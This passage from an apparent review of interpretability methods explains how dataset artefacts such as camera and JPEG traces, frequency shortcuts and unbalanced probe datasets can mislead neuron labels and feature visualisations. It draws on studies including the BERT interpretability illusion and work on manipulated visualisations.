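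The philosopher Cameron Buckner proposed a category between signal and noise for such cases. Buckner (2020), *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, is mainly about patterns that networks can use but people cannot see, and it treats an artefact as a pattern that the method of processing has introduced. A lens flare, for example, reveals where a light source is, although the scene itself contains no flare. Whether such a pattern is a flaw depends on what someone wants to know. The same is true of a dataset artefact, although it comes from the choice of photographs and not from the network. Graffiti may help a model classify ImageNet's pictures, but it is useless for counting freight cars in a city.

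Buckner suggests applying several independent methods to the same data, since a pattern they all find is less likely to be an artefact of any one method. Several networks found the feeder, so by this test it is not an artefact of one network. But they all learned from the same photographs, so their agreement cannot show that the pattern holds outside ImageNet.

The longer version of the argument adds a test of whether changing a predictive feature can change what it predicts. Buckner once suffered migraine auras, a visual disturbance, whenever he cycled through a certain forest in sunshine. The aura predicted the forest perfectly, but changing it would not have changed the trees. Graffiti fails the test in the same way, because spraying a wall does not bring a freight car. Hanging up a feeder, however, can bring hummingbirds, so the network has learned something true about the world and only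 overestimates its strength.

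## Camera and compression traces

Photographs carry marks from the camera that took them and the software that processed them. Unlike a bird feeder or a watermark, most of these marks are too faint for people to notice, but networks can learn to detect any that help predict the label.

### How cameras and software mark a photograph

Forensic analysts use camera and compression traces to find out whether someone has altered a photograph. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (Verdoliva, 2020) describes several sources of these traces. A lens focuses different colours in slightly different places, so the colour channels do not line up exactly. Each element of a typical sensor records only red, green or blue, and the camera estimates the other two colours from neighbouring pixels. This estimation leaves a faint repeating pattern that differs between camera models. Small manufacturing flaws in the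 sensor add a noise pattern specific to that camera.

JPEG compression also leaves traces. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, represents each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. With a step size of 10, a strength of 23 becomes 20, and with a step size of 4 it becomes 24. Lower quality settings use larger steps, which save space but leave small jumps at the edges of the blocks. Many JPEG files also store colour at a lower resolution than brightness (chroma subsampling). Resizing computes each new pixel from several old ones, which leaves a repeating pattern. Sharpening exaggerates the difference between a picture and a blurred copy of it.

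These traces can correlate with class labels because people photograph and publish different subjects in different ways. A photographer uses a different lens and exposure time for a bird than for a kitchen. ImageNet's pictures also come from many websites, which often resize, sharpen or recompress them. If one website supplied many of the pictures for "carton" and few for "hummingbird", its compression settings would be weak evidence for "carton".

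### Traces in finished encoders

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders for such traces. They processed each ImageNet picture with a randomly chosen setting, then trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the encoder's output. The six JPEG settings combined three quality levels (75, 85 and 95) with two kinds of chroma subsampling. A linear classifier computes weighted sums of activations, as a network's last layer does, so if it can predict the JPEG setting, some direction in activation space carries information about compression.

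The best results came from encoders trained to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP. Some exceeded 80% accuracy for JPEG, sharpening and resizing, where guessing would give 17%, 33% and 33%. Several networks trained on ImageNet labels also did well, while self-supervised encoders, which learn without labels or captions, generally did worst. All the pictures first went through the encoder's usual resizing and cropping. Resizing destroys much of the fine structure that forensic analysts rely on, but some of it evidently survived.

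Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with records of the camera and its settings. They hid the central 95% of each photograph, because an encoder might otherwise predict the camera from the subject. Encoders could no longer recognise ImageNet's classes with so little visible, but they could still pick up traces of the camera. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be correct 11% of the time, while every caption-trained encoder was correct more than 20% of the time, and some more than 30%.

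The traces also affect which pictures an encoder represents as similar. Ramos and colleagues classified each test picture by the labels of its nearest neighbours, the training pictures with the most similar representations. In one condition, training pictures of the correct class had the same JPEG setting as the test picture and all others had a different one. In the opposite condition, only pictures of the wrong classes shared its setting. An encoder unaffected by compression would be equally accurate in both, but many were less accurate in the second, especially those trained with captions.

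A similar test used 730 pairs of photographs, with each pair showing the same scene taken with a modern smartphone and an older digital camera. Given one photograph, the encoder had to find the other in the pair. One encoder was nearly perfect when the distracting photographs came from a different type of camera than the query, but fell below 85% when they came from the same type. Some of this drop may reflect visible differences, since newer phones process colour and contrast differently from older cameras.

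### The association in ImageNet

Ramos and colleagues could not determine why encoders retain these traces. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, attribute them to correlations between processing or camera settings and the labels or captions used in training. They use two measures of a model's sensitivity:

- Metadata prediction is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts a setting from the model's representation.
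- Distraction is the difference in accuracy between the two nearest-neighbour conditions described above. For cameras, it is the difference in how often the model finds the matching photograph.

A model can score high on metadata prediction and low on distraction if its features encode compression but this has little effect on which images have similar features.

They measured the association between JPEG settings and classes with Cramér's V,

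V = √(χ² / (n × min(r − 1, c − 1))),

where n is the number of pictures, r the number of classes and c the number of JPEG settings. The statistic χ² measures how far the counts for each combination of class and setting depart from what one would expect if the two were unrelated. V is 0 for no association and 1 for the strongest possible one.

V was 0.047 for ImageNet-1k and 0.067 for the larger ImageNet-21k. Stojnić and colleagues acknowledge that these values are low and hard to interpret, and rely on the comparison between them. Part of each value may be due to chance. With 1,000 classes and 1.28 million pictures, settings unrelated to class would give an uncorrected V of about √(999 / 1,281,167), or 0.028. The corresponding figure for ImageNet-21k is about 0.04. Subtracting the square of the chance value from V² and taking the square root leaves about 0.04 for ImageNet-1k and 0.05 for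 ImageNet-21k, so the association still seems stronger in the larger collection.

Four network architectures were more sensitive to metadata when trained on ImageNet-21k than on ImageNet-1k. This is weak evidence for the explanation, because ImageNet-21k also has many more images and classes, and the training methods differed slightly.

### Tying JPEG settings to classes

Stojnić and colleagues therefore created the correlation themselves. They combined 11 JPEG quality levels, from 75 to 95, with two kinds of chroma subsampling to get 22 settings, and randomly assigned one to each class of ImageNet-1k. They then recompressed every training picture, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each version of the dataset.

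In this scheme V approximately equals p. At p = 50%, about 52% of a class's pictures have its assigned setting and about 2% have each of the others. At p = 100%, the setting alone narrows the 1,000 classes to about 45, which provides log₂ 22, or 4.46, bits of information about the label, compared with 0.52 bits from a perfect dog detector. Even at p = 5%, close to the V measured in the original dataset, the setting would provide about 0.03 bits, more than twice as much as a perfect detector for a single class. A weak correlation can therefore still lower the training loss.

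As p rose, JPEG settings became easier to predict from the networks' representations, and distraction increased. Resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture also became easier to predict, although only compression had been tied to the classes. The networks had apparently learned to represent a range of fine pixel-level signals. Vision transformers gave similar results, as did a version of the experiment that tied classes to 13 picture sizes instead of JPEG settings.

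Accuracy on the original validation images hardly changed when the correlation was weak but fell clearly when it was strong. On validation images recompressed according to the same assignment as the training set, accuracy rose with p. A model can therefore score higher by using the shortcut when the test set shares the training set's correlation, as with the tagged horse pictures in PASCAL VOC.

The network trained at p = 0 is the control. Its training pictures were recompressed like the others, but with settings unrelated to their classes. Its metadata prediction for JPEG was close to chance, so training on recompressed pictures is not enough to make a network represent compression. Any increase at higher values of p must come from the correlation between compression settings and class, because nothing else about the training differed.

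The p = 0 network also scored lower on JPEG prediction than a network trained on the original ImageNet-1k, which scored 37.3%. Stojnić and colleagues take this as confirmation that the original dataset's correlations matter. This comparison is harder to interpret, however, because recompression both broke the link with the classes and exposed the network to every class at a wide range of settings, which may have taught it to ignore compression.

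Stojnić and colleagues also trained a network on pictures that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, had produced for ImageNet's classes, all saved with the same high-quality JPEG settings. The network's metadata prediction was still 29.9% for JPEG and 61.6% for resizing. They suggest that the generator reproduces traces from its own training photographs. Networks might also retain some sensitivity to compression unless their training pictures vary enough in it. The earlier controlled experiment shows that correlations increase sensitivity, but not how much of an ordinary ImageNet model's sensitivity they explain.

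In all the networks tested, JPEG settings were already easy to predict after the second of ResNet-50's five blocks of layers, and easier still after the third. In deeper blocks, prediction became less accurate for the network trained on the original pictures, but kept improving when the training data had a strong correlation. A researcher is thus more likely to find compression features in the middle layers of an ordinary ImageNet network than in the last layer.

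### Camera settings and captions

Captions can play the same role as class labels. Stojnić and colleagues examined about 40 million pictures with camera metadata in Re-LAION-2B, a collection of web images with captions, and sorted the captions into 6,238 topics. Pictures with football captions tended to have longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. Aperture also differed between pictures with wedding captions and those with eyewear captions.

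They then drew three sets of 6.4 million pictures and trained a model on each with CLIP's method. The first set, a random sample, had a V of 0.255 between topics and combinations of camera settings. For the second, they strengthened the association to 0.396 by choosing pictures from the 40 most common topics for each combination, and for the third they weakened it to 0.166 by evening out the topics. The model trained on the set with the strongest association had the most distraction and the lowest accuracy at recognising ImageNet classes. Metadata prediction gave a less clear result. Selecting pictures by topic also changes the content a model is trained on, though topics common in the random sample were generally common in the other two sets.

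### Reducing the sensitivity

Many training methods use augmentation, which randomly alters pictures so that a network learns to ignore the changes. Ramos and colleagues suspected that self-supervised encoders retain fewer traces because their training uses strong augmentations. They trained a CLIP-style model with and without changes to colour and sharpness, and the changes greatly reduced its ability to predict processing settings. SigLIP, another caption-trained encoder, is an exception because it represents relatively little about JPEG despite training without heavy augmentation.

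Stojnić and colleagues found that adding blur to a ResNet-50's usual augmentations made the model less sensitive to processing but had little effect on its sensitivity to cameras. Combining blur with random colour changes and conversion to greyscale reduced both sensitivities.

They also developed a repair for trained models, which adds one linear layer after the encoder. They train a classifier to predict the JPEG setting from the layer's output, then train the layer to make this prediction harder while keeping its output close to the original representation. They alternate these two steps ten times. The table shows both methods applied to a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet-1k.

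| Treatment | JPEG prediction (%) | Resizing prediction (%) | Manufacturer prediction (%) | Class accuracy (%) | JPEG distraction | Resizing distraction | Camera distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training | 37.3 | 63.4 | 23.8 | 78.2 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Extra augmentations | 30.7 | 53.1 | 21.4 | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Added linear layer | 31.2 | 56.1 | 19.4 | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
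| Both | 24.7 | 46.9 | 18.9 | 76.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Guessing | 16.7 | 33.3 | 11.1 | 0.1 | – | – | – |

The layer was trained only against JPEG settings, but it also reduced sensitivity to resizing and cameras. It lowered this network's class accuracy by one point, although accuracy in other encoders generally stayed the same or rose slightly. With both treatments, a linear classifier still predicted every setting better than chance.

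The augmentations also raised accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet's classes from 26.4% to 30.0%. Reduced sensitivity to metadata may have contributed, but training on greyscale pictures may also have helped, since sketches have little colour.

### Why one repair can help with several traces

Stojnić and colleagues point out that their results contradict those of Li and colleagues, who found that suppressing one shortcut strengthened others, but the two studies examined different shortcuts. A network can detect a background without detecting the object beside a car, whereas compression, resizing and camera model all change fine detail, so features that detect one may also respond to the others. This would explain why tying only JPEG settings to classes increased sensitivity to resizing, and why training against JPEG settings reduced it.

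The two studies also measured different things. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on pictures in which one cue pointed to the wrong class. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows mathematically how that accuracy can fall even if the network does not rely more on the remaining cue. In its simplified model, a prediction is correct if the combined strength of the true feature and the cues that agree with it exceeds the strength of the cues that conflict with it.

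For example, suppose a car's shape has a strength of 1, the background 1.5 and the object beside the car 2 (these numbers are invented). If only the object is misleading, the total is 1 + 1.5 − 2 = 0.5 and the prediction is correct. If training removes the background cue, the total becomes 1 − 2 = −1 and the prediction is wrong. When both cues are misleading, removing the background cue raises the total from −2.5 to −1, but the prediction is still wrong. Alavi proves that in this model removing a shortcut never lowers accuracy on the worst-affected group of pictures, although it can lower accuracy on others. The model treats shortcuts as separate features, which suits backgrounds and objects better than overlapping camera traces.

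### Frequency shortcuts

Other shortcuts involve spatial frequency, which is how finely a pattern repeats across a picture. The Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves, with low frequencies for gradual changes in brightness and high frequencies for fine detail.

*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) looks for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class. The method divides the frequency range into large patches, tries many random selections of 60% of them, and keeps the selections with the lowest loss on the class's pictures. It then repeats the search within these selections using smaller patches. After six stages, about 5% (0.6⁶) of the frequencies remain.

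The clearest case was "window screen". ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the ordinary pictures of this class, but 94% of the same pictures reduced to the selected frequencies. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network relies mainly on a simple texture and has learned little else about the class. But their criterion uses only pictures of that class. If the filter made any photograph look like a mesh, the network might classify them all as "window screen", so the 94% does not show that these frequencies distinguish window screens from other things.

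Across ImageNet, networks were more accurate on classes with frequency shortcuts than on other classes, including on new photographs and on pictures with added noise or blur. They were less accurate on the shortcut classes when tested on cartoons, paintings and toys, which often lack the original textures. One transformer had more frequency shortcuts than ResNet-50 and was about as accurate on ordinary pictures, but it classified 57.7% of the noisy and blurred pictures correctly, against 48.9% for ResNet-50. Frequency shortcuts can therefore be useful as long as the texture is present.

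These shortcuts can involve coarse patterns as well as fine detail. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks trained on images of subjects such as tissue samples and textiles relied on a few low frequencies, even though higher ones predicted the class better. Some frequency shortcuts correspond to visible textures, such as a zebra's stripes. Compression and resizing also change the frequencies in a picture, but Wang and colleagues did not separate these effects from those of the objects' own textures.

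### Why top-activating images hide these features

A neuron might respond to pictures with a certain JPEG setting, whatever they show. A person looking at its top-activating images would see their subjects but not the setting they share. In the experiment with p = 100%, about 45 unrelated classes share each setting, so the top images might show a teapot, a lizard and a bus. A researcher would probably call the neuron polysemantic, although it responds to a single property. If most pictures with that setting came from one class, the researcher might instead name the neuron after that class.

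Looking more closely at the top images may not reveal these traces, because the software that displays the images often shrinks or re-saves them, which can erase the original trace or replace it with another. Heatmaps also miss such traces. Feature visualisation might produce a faint grid or speckle, which is easy to mistake for noise from the optimisation.

The trace may also be spread over many neurons. If so, no neuron's top images will reveal it, just as the top images of InceptionV1's dog neurons would not reveal that the neurons also respond to cars. The linear classifiers in these studies combine all the activations in a representation, so they do not show that any single neuron detects compression.

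A researcher who suspects that a feature responds to JPEG compression can save one photograph with several JPEG settings and compare the feature's responses. Because the subject stays the same, any consistent difference must come from the compression. Feature visualisations suggested what to test for the watermark units in *DORA*, but they may give no such clue for a compression feature.

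## How the inspection images change what a feature seems to mean

The top-activating images of a compression feature can hide what it detects, because people cannot see the compression trace the images share. Top-activating images can also make a feature seem to detect something it does not, if the probe dataset contains too much of one kind of thing. ImageNet has so many dogs that probing with it can make a feature look more like a dog detector than it is, an error that comes from the dataset and not from the network's weights.

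### A fur detector that looks like a dog detector

Suppose a unit responds equally to all fur, and 80% of the furry pictures in the probe dataset show dogs (an invented figure). The nine top-activating images are then a random draw from the furry pictures, and on average 9 × 0.8 = 7.2 of them show dogs. There is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that all nine show dogs and a 74% chance that at least seven do. A researcher who sees seven dogs, a cat and a bear could easily label the unit "dog" and dismiss the other two images as noise.

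ImageNet's validation set is a little less lopsided. Tsipras and colleagues count 130 classes of dogs and 88 of other mammals. Each class has 50 validation pictures, so dogs make up about 60% of the mammal pictures. Their share of the pictures of furry mammals is slightly higher, since whales and elephants have no fur. If each of the nine top images has a 60% chance of showing a dog, an average of 5.4 will show dogs, and the chance that at least seven do is 23%. Dogs probably make up a larger share of the pictures that show properties such as floppy ears.

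One correction is to sample evenly across kinds of animal. If the probe dataset has equal numbers of ten kinds of furry animal, the fur unit's nine top images include 0.9 dogs on average and cover about six kinds, while a real dog detector's top nine would still all be dogs. This makes the two units easy to tell apart, whereas with the original set, a top nine of all dogs is only about seven times as likely from a dog detector as from a fur detector.

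Balanced sampling is not enough if the unit has a slight preference. Suppose it responds with 1.0 to dog fur, 0.9 to all other fur and 0 to everything else. The nine top images then all show dogs, even in the balanced set. Looking at pictures from several levels of activation solves this. Those near 0.9 show cats, bears and rabbits, which rules out "dog" as a full description. A hairless dog among those near 0 would show that being a dog is not enough to activate the unit. Balanced sampling is still needed, because without it 80% of the pictures at the highest level would be dogs even if the unit responded equally to all fur.

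Some labelling methods use more of the activation range. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) gives a neuron a separate description for each of several activation ranges. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. For the slightly biased unit, that sum could be 1.0 × "dog fur" + 0.9 × "other fur".

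### One language-model neuron with three readings

The best-known demonstration of the problem comes from a language model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied the final layer of BERT, which represents each sentence with 768 neurons. They ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through the model: Quora questions, passages from a question-answering dataset based on Wikipedia, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

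The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from the question-answering passages described events and began with a date, and those from the novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who inspected only one corpus would have found a clear meaning for the neuron, but a different one depending on the corpus.

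To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in activation space, or ten sentences drawn at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not which of the three types it was.

| Type of set | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
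|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The annotators found far fewer patterns in random sentences, so they were not simply imagining them. The patterns also differed between corpora, and the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Random directions produced patterns as readily as neurons did, so a clear pattern in the top ten sentences was not evidence that the model used that direction for anything in particular. The annotators also varied a good deal, with one finding 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

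Bolukbasi and colleagues give two reasons for the effect. First, the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, distinct enough that a linear classifier could predict a sentence's corpus from its activations. Second, sentences with similar activations within a region tend to have similar content. The ten sentences in a corpus that activate a neuron most therefore often come from one small part of the region and have something in common, regardless of what the neuron responds to elsewhere.

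Comparing activations across corpora provides a partial check. When the researchers compared a neuron's top ten activations in two corpora, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more than any from the other, so the weaker corpus showed only a moderate response. A researcher who sees one corpus cannot tell which case applies. A few unusual sentences also recur. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the others supplied 48% of all top activations in that corpus, though the illusion remained when these were left out.

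### Global and dataset-level directions

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of meaningful direction. Along a global concept direction, a concept becomes more common wherever in activation space one starts. If mathematics has such a direction, moving along it leads to more mathematical sentences among Quora questions and among sentences from novels. A dataset-level direction has this property only in the region where one corpus lies. (They also describe local concepts, which form clusters but have no direction.)

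They tested for both kinds by using words as stand-ins for concepts. For each neuron, they divided a corpus into five groups of sentences by activation, then checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one group to the next. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs within single corpora, but for only 1.9% in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce in four corpora at once. BERT therefore seems to have some global directions, but most of the trends in one corpus did not hold in the others. Noise in the counts of rarer words probably makes the difference look larger than it is.

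In the fur example, "more activation means more dogs" is a statement about the dataset. It is true in a probe dataset where most furry things are dogs and false in a collection of farm animals, while "more activation means more fur" is true in both.

The reasoning about BERT also applies to image models, though the percentages do not. It requires only that the probe dataset cover a limited part of the possible inputs and that inputs with similar activations resemble one another. ImageNet meets the first condition with its 1,000 chosen classes. The second holds at least in the later layers of image networks, where Huh and colleagues found that pictures with similar activations often belong to the same class. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggested looking for the illusion in images.

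### One scene classifier, two labelled datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues used two probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103), to compare explanations of a whole scene classifier, a ResNet18 trained on Places365. One of the classifier's neurons matched "pool-table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other. Both datasets belong to Broden, the labelled collection used in Network Dissection.

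The first method predicts the classifier's output from a weighted list of the concepts in a picture. The most important concepts for an ice hockey arena were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard when the method used pictures from ADE20k, but a plaything and a road when it used Pascal. "Dog" was among the top concepts for a cornfield with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

The second method was Network Dissection, which assigns labels to individual neurons. Ramaswamy and colleagues report in their main text that 60 of the 123 neurons labelled with both datasets received very different labels, but their appendix lists 69. Only seven of those 69 passed the method's threshold for both labels, so neurons that respond to several unrelated things don't explain most of the differences.

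Some disagreements are less serious than others, because many labels barely passed the threshold of 0.04. One neuron matched "tent" with an overlap of 0.042 in ADE20k and "bus" with an overlap of 0.279 in Pascal. "Bus" is presumably much more accurate. Even a perfect bus detector could produce such a result, because the method always uses the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations. If buses cover only 0.01% of a dataset's total image area, the overlap can be at most 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, which is below the threshold. The method then assigns another label or none.

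The third method, TCAV, starts with a concept and looks for its direction in activation space. It trains a linear classifier to separate pictures with the concept from pictures without it and uses the classifier's weights as the direction. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this separately on ADE20k and Pascal for 32 concepts that were reasonably common in both. The classifiers worked well, with average AUCs of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. Yet the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Across five examples, the similarity ranged from −0.02 for "rock" to 0.27 for "ceiling".

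If several neurons carry much the same information, two classifiers can give weight to different ones and still agree on most pictures, so the low similarity is less worrying than it seems. It does show that "the direction for rock" depends on more than the network.

Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the disagreements to differences between the datasets. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. Bedroom pictures in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while those in ADE20k show the whole room.

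They also measured how well each probe dataset represents the classifier's training data. They reset the classifier's last layer and retrained it on the probe pictures to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained layer reproduced them for 63.7% of pictures with Pascal and 75.7% with ADE20k, although it could use all the network's features. An explanation limited to labelled concepts can hardly do better. They therefore recommend a probe dataset that resembles the training data.

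A dataset similar to the training set is the right choice for describing what usually activates a unit when an ImageNet model is in ordinary use. But the most similar dataset also has the same dogs, watermarks and bird feeders, so it is the worst one for finding out which property of the pictures activates the unit. To find out whether a unit detects dogs or fur, a researcher needs pictures in which the two appear separately.

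### Why a stable label can still be wrong

A researcher with only one probe dataset might test a neuron's label by resampling that dataset. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) draw 100 new datasets from the original, with replacement, and label the neuron using each one. They keep the most frequent labels until these account for 95 of the 100 results. On neurons of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, labels from Network Dissection were more stable than those from CLIP-Dissect, a method that uses CLIP to compare neurons with written concepts. CLIP-Dissect also gave abstract labels such as "fostering".

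The method's mathematics assumes that the probe images are a random sample from the population of interest, so it accounts for sampling variation but not for a change of population. If "dog" is on the list of possible labels and "fur" is not, the fur unit will be labelled "dog" in nearly every resample, because each resample has about the same proportion of dogs as the original.

Yan and colleagues also show how the frequency of a concept affects the precision of its score. If a fraction ρ of n probe images contain the concept, the error in an AUC is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

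√(ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n)).

With ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and δ = 5%, the error bound is 0.02 for "dog", which covers 130 classes, but 0.19 for a concept that covers only one class. ImageNet can therefore be used to test the label "dog" quite precisely, but a label such as "otter" could look much better or worse than it is. More images of the rare concept would reduce its error.

### The case against looking only at the top

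Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, accept that the choice of probe dataset matters but see another cause of the BERT illusion. They believe Bolukbasi and colleagues went wrong by looking only at the sentences with the highest activations. This check measures how many of the strongly activating inputs fit the label, but not how many inputs that fit the label leave the neuron inactive.

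The two questions correspond to two scores. Oikarinen and colleagues define recall as the share of activating inputs that contain the concept, and precision as the share of inputs with the concept that activate the neuron. A third score, intersection over union (IoU), divides the number of inputs that have both by the number that have at least one. They illustrate these scores with a neuron for pets, but the fur unit works equally well. Suppose a probe dataset has 200 pictures of animals, of which 100 show fur and activate the unit, and 80 of those 100 show dogs. In the balanced version, ten of the 100 furry pictures show dogs.

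| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU | IoU in the balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Fur | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall cannot separate "fur" from "animal", which is too broad, and precision cannot separate it from "dog", which is too narrow. IoU identifies "fur" in both datasets.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two sanity checks for scores. The missing labels test starts with the best label for a neuron and deletes half of its positive marks at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The extra labels test adds marks to random inputs until the concept is twice as common, which makes it too broad. Either change should lower the score. They ran both tests on vision and language models, including neurons in hidden and final layers, and counted a score as falling if it dropped by more than 0.001. To pass, a score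 had to fall for over 90% of neurons in each test and in a matching simulation with ideal neurons.

| Score | Fell with missing labels (%) | Fell with extra labels (%) | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7 | 0.0 | No |
| Precision | 45.7 | 99.8 | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | No |
| AUC | 95.0 | 59.2 | No |
| IoU | 93.6 | 99.8 | Yes |
| F1-score | 93.7 | 99.8 | Yes |
| Correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | Yes |
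| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8 | 60.3 | No |

Cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve also passed, bringing the total to five of the 18 scores. In another test on units whose meaning was already known, such as a classifier's class outputs, correlation was best at ranking correct labels above wrong ones.

Most failures came from rare concepts. If a concept appears in 0.1% of inputs, nearly all inputs neither contain it nor activate its neuron, and these inputs largely determine a score such as accuracy. Rarity also explains the last row. Many studies of language models save effort by scoring a label on a mixture of top inputs and random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. Doubling the number of inputs marked as containing a 0.1% concept adds marks to another 0.1% of inputs, and a sample of 25 random inputs will include one of those only about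 once in 40 samples. The test therefore seldom reveals that the label has become too broad. The mixture is still usable if the inputs are weighted to undo the oversampling.

These results make a strong case against judging a label by the top images alone. They do not show that relying on the top inputs caused the BERT illusion, though Oikarinen and colleagues believe it did. One of the original BERT experiments is evidence against this being the full explanation. It tested five groups of sentences covering the whole range of activations, and most of the trends it found in one corpus were still absent from others.

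The fur table supports the same conclusion. "Dog" has an IoU of 0.8 in the first dataset, so it would be chosen as the label if "fur" were not among the candidates. Only the balanced set shows that "dog" is a poor label. If every furry thing in the probe dataset were a dog, "dog" and "fur" would apply to exactly the same pictures, and no score could distinguish them. A better score can only use the counterexamples that the dataset contains, such as pictures of furry things that are not dogs.

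### Synthesised images and what they leave out

Feature visualisation can also mislead, even though it needs no probe images and draws only what raises the activation. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) recommends the method for that reason, but gives an example of a fur unit that first looked like a dog unit. The synthesised picture for unit 143 in a middle layer of InceptionV1 seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Olah and colleagues then synthesised several pictures at once and rewarded them for differing from one another. Some had no eyes, and what the pictures still shared was mostly the texture of fur. Photographs broadly confirmed this, and one that activated the unit showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

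A single synthesised picture shows one way to activate a unit strongly, but it may miss others and doesn't show what activates the unit moderately. *Feature Visualization* notes that photographs have an advantage here, because a researcher can examine them at every level of activation. Rewarding variety among several synthesised pictures can reveal other ways to activate the unit, but it can also add details unrelated to the unit, such as eyes.

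Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, raise more basic doubts. They first built networks whose visualisations are false. In InceptionV1 they took a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthesised pictures. With a large constant k, a new unit can then compute

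A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)).

The first term is zero for a photograph, so A equals F. The second term is zero for a picture being synthesised, so A equals D. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a doughnut. Modifying every unit in the last layer this way lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Another method gave all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation, with no change in accuracy.

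Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They synthesised a picture for each class score and compared the activations it caused in earlier layers with those caused by photographs of the class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and a pizza. The synthesised pictures scored roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

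They conclude that visualisations do not explain how the network processes photographs. The result is strong evidence about class scores, where the correct answer is known. Its implications are less clear for units in the middle of the network, such as the fur unit, which have fewer layers before them and respond to simpler things.

In the third part of the paper, Geirhos and colleagues prove a limit on what visualisations can guarantee. A perfect visualisation would give the inputs with the highest and lowest activation, along with those two values. For neural networks in general, you cannot use these to predict the response to a new picture any better than by always guessing the midpoint, because for any unit there is another with the same two extreme inputs and a very different response elsewhere. This does not imply that visualisations usually mislead. But it applies directly to the slightly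 biased unit. Even a perfect visualisation, showing that dog fur gives the highest activation, would not show whether a bear would score 0.9 or 0.

They advise using visualisations to find hypotheses rather than confirm them, and combining them with photographs. The two sometimes agree. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), synthesised pictures for six concept directions, including "pool table" and "horse", were consistent with the photographs that best matched those directions. Such agreement rules out some errors, but both methods focus on the extreme end of the response range and can miss the same moderate responses.

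### How the dataset returns through the prior

Other researchers have tried to make the synthesised pictures more natural. Without any constraint, optimisation produces noise that activates the unit strongly but is meaningless to a person. The usual remedies, such as blurring or shifting the picture between steps, only discourage this noise, while stronger ones make the picture resemble real images. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) does this by matching statistical distributions from real pictures, and gets more recognisable results on modern networks. But *Feature Visualization* had already warned that with a strong learned model of real images, it becomes unclear which parts of the picture come from the network and which come from that model.

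The fur example makes the problem exact. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce pictures that activate a feature while staying as close as possible to natural images. If p(x) is the probability of picture x among natural images and s(x) is the feature's activation, their method aims to draw pictures with probability

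q(x) = p(x) × exp(βs(x)) / Z,

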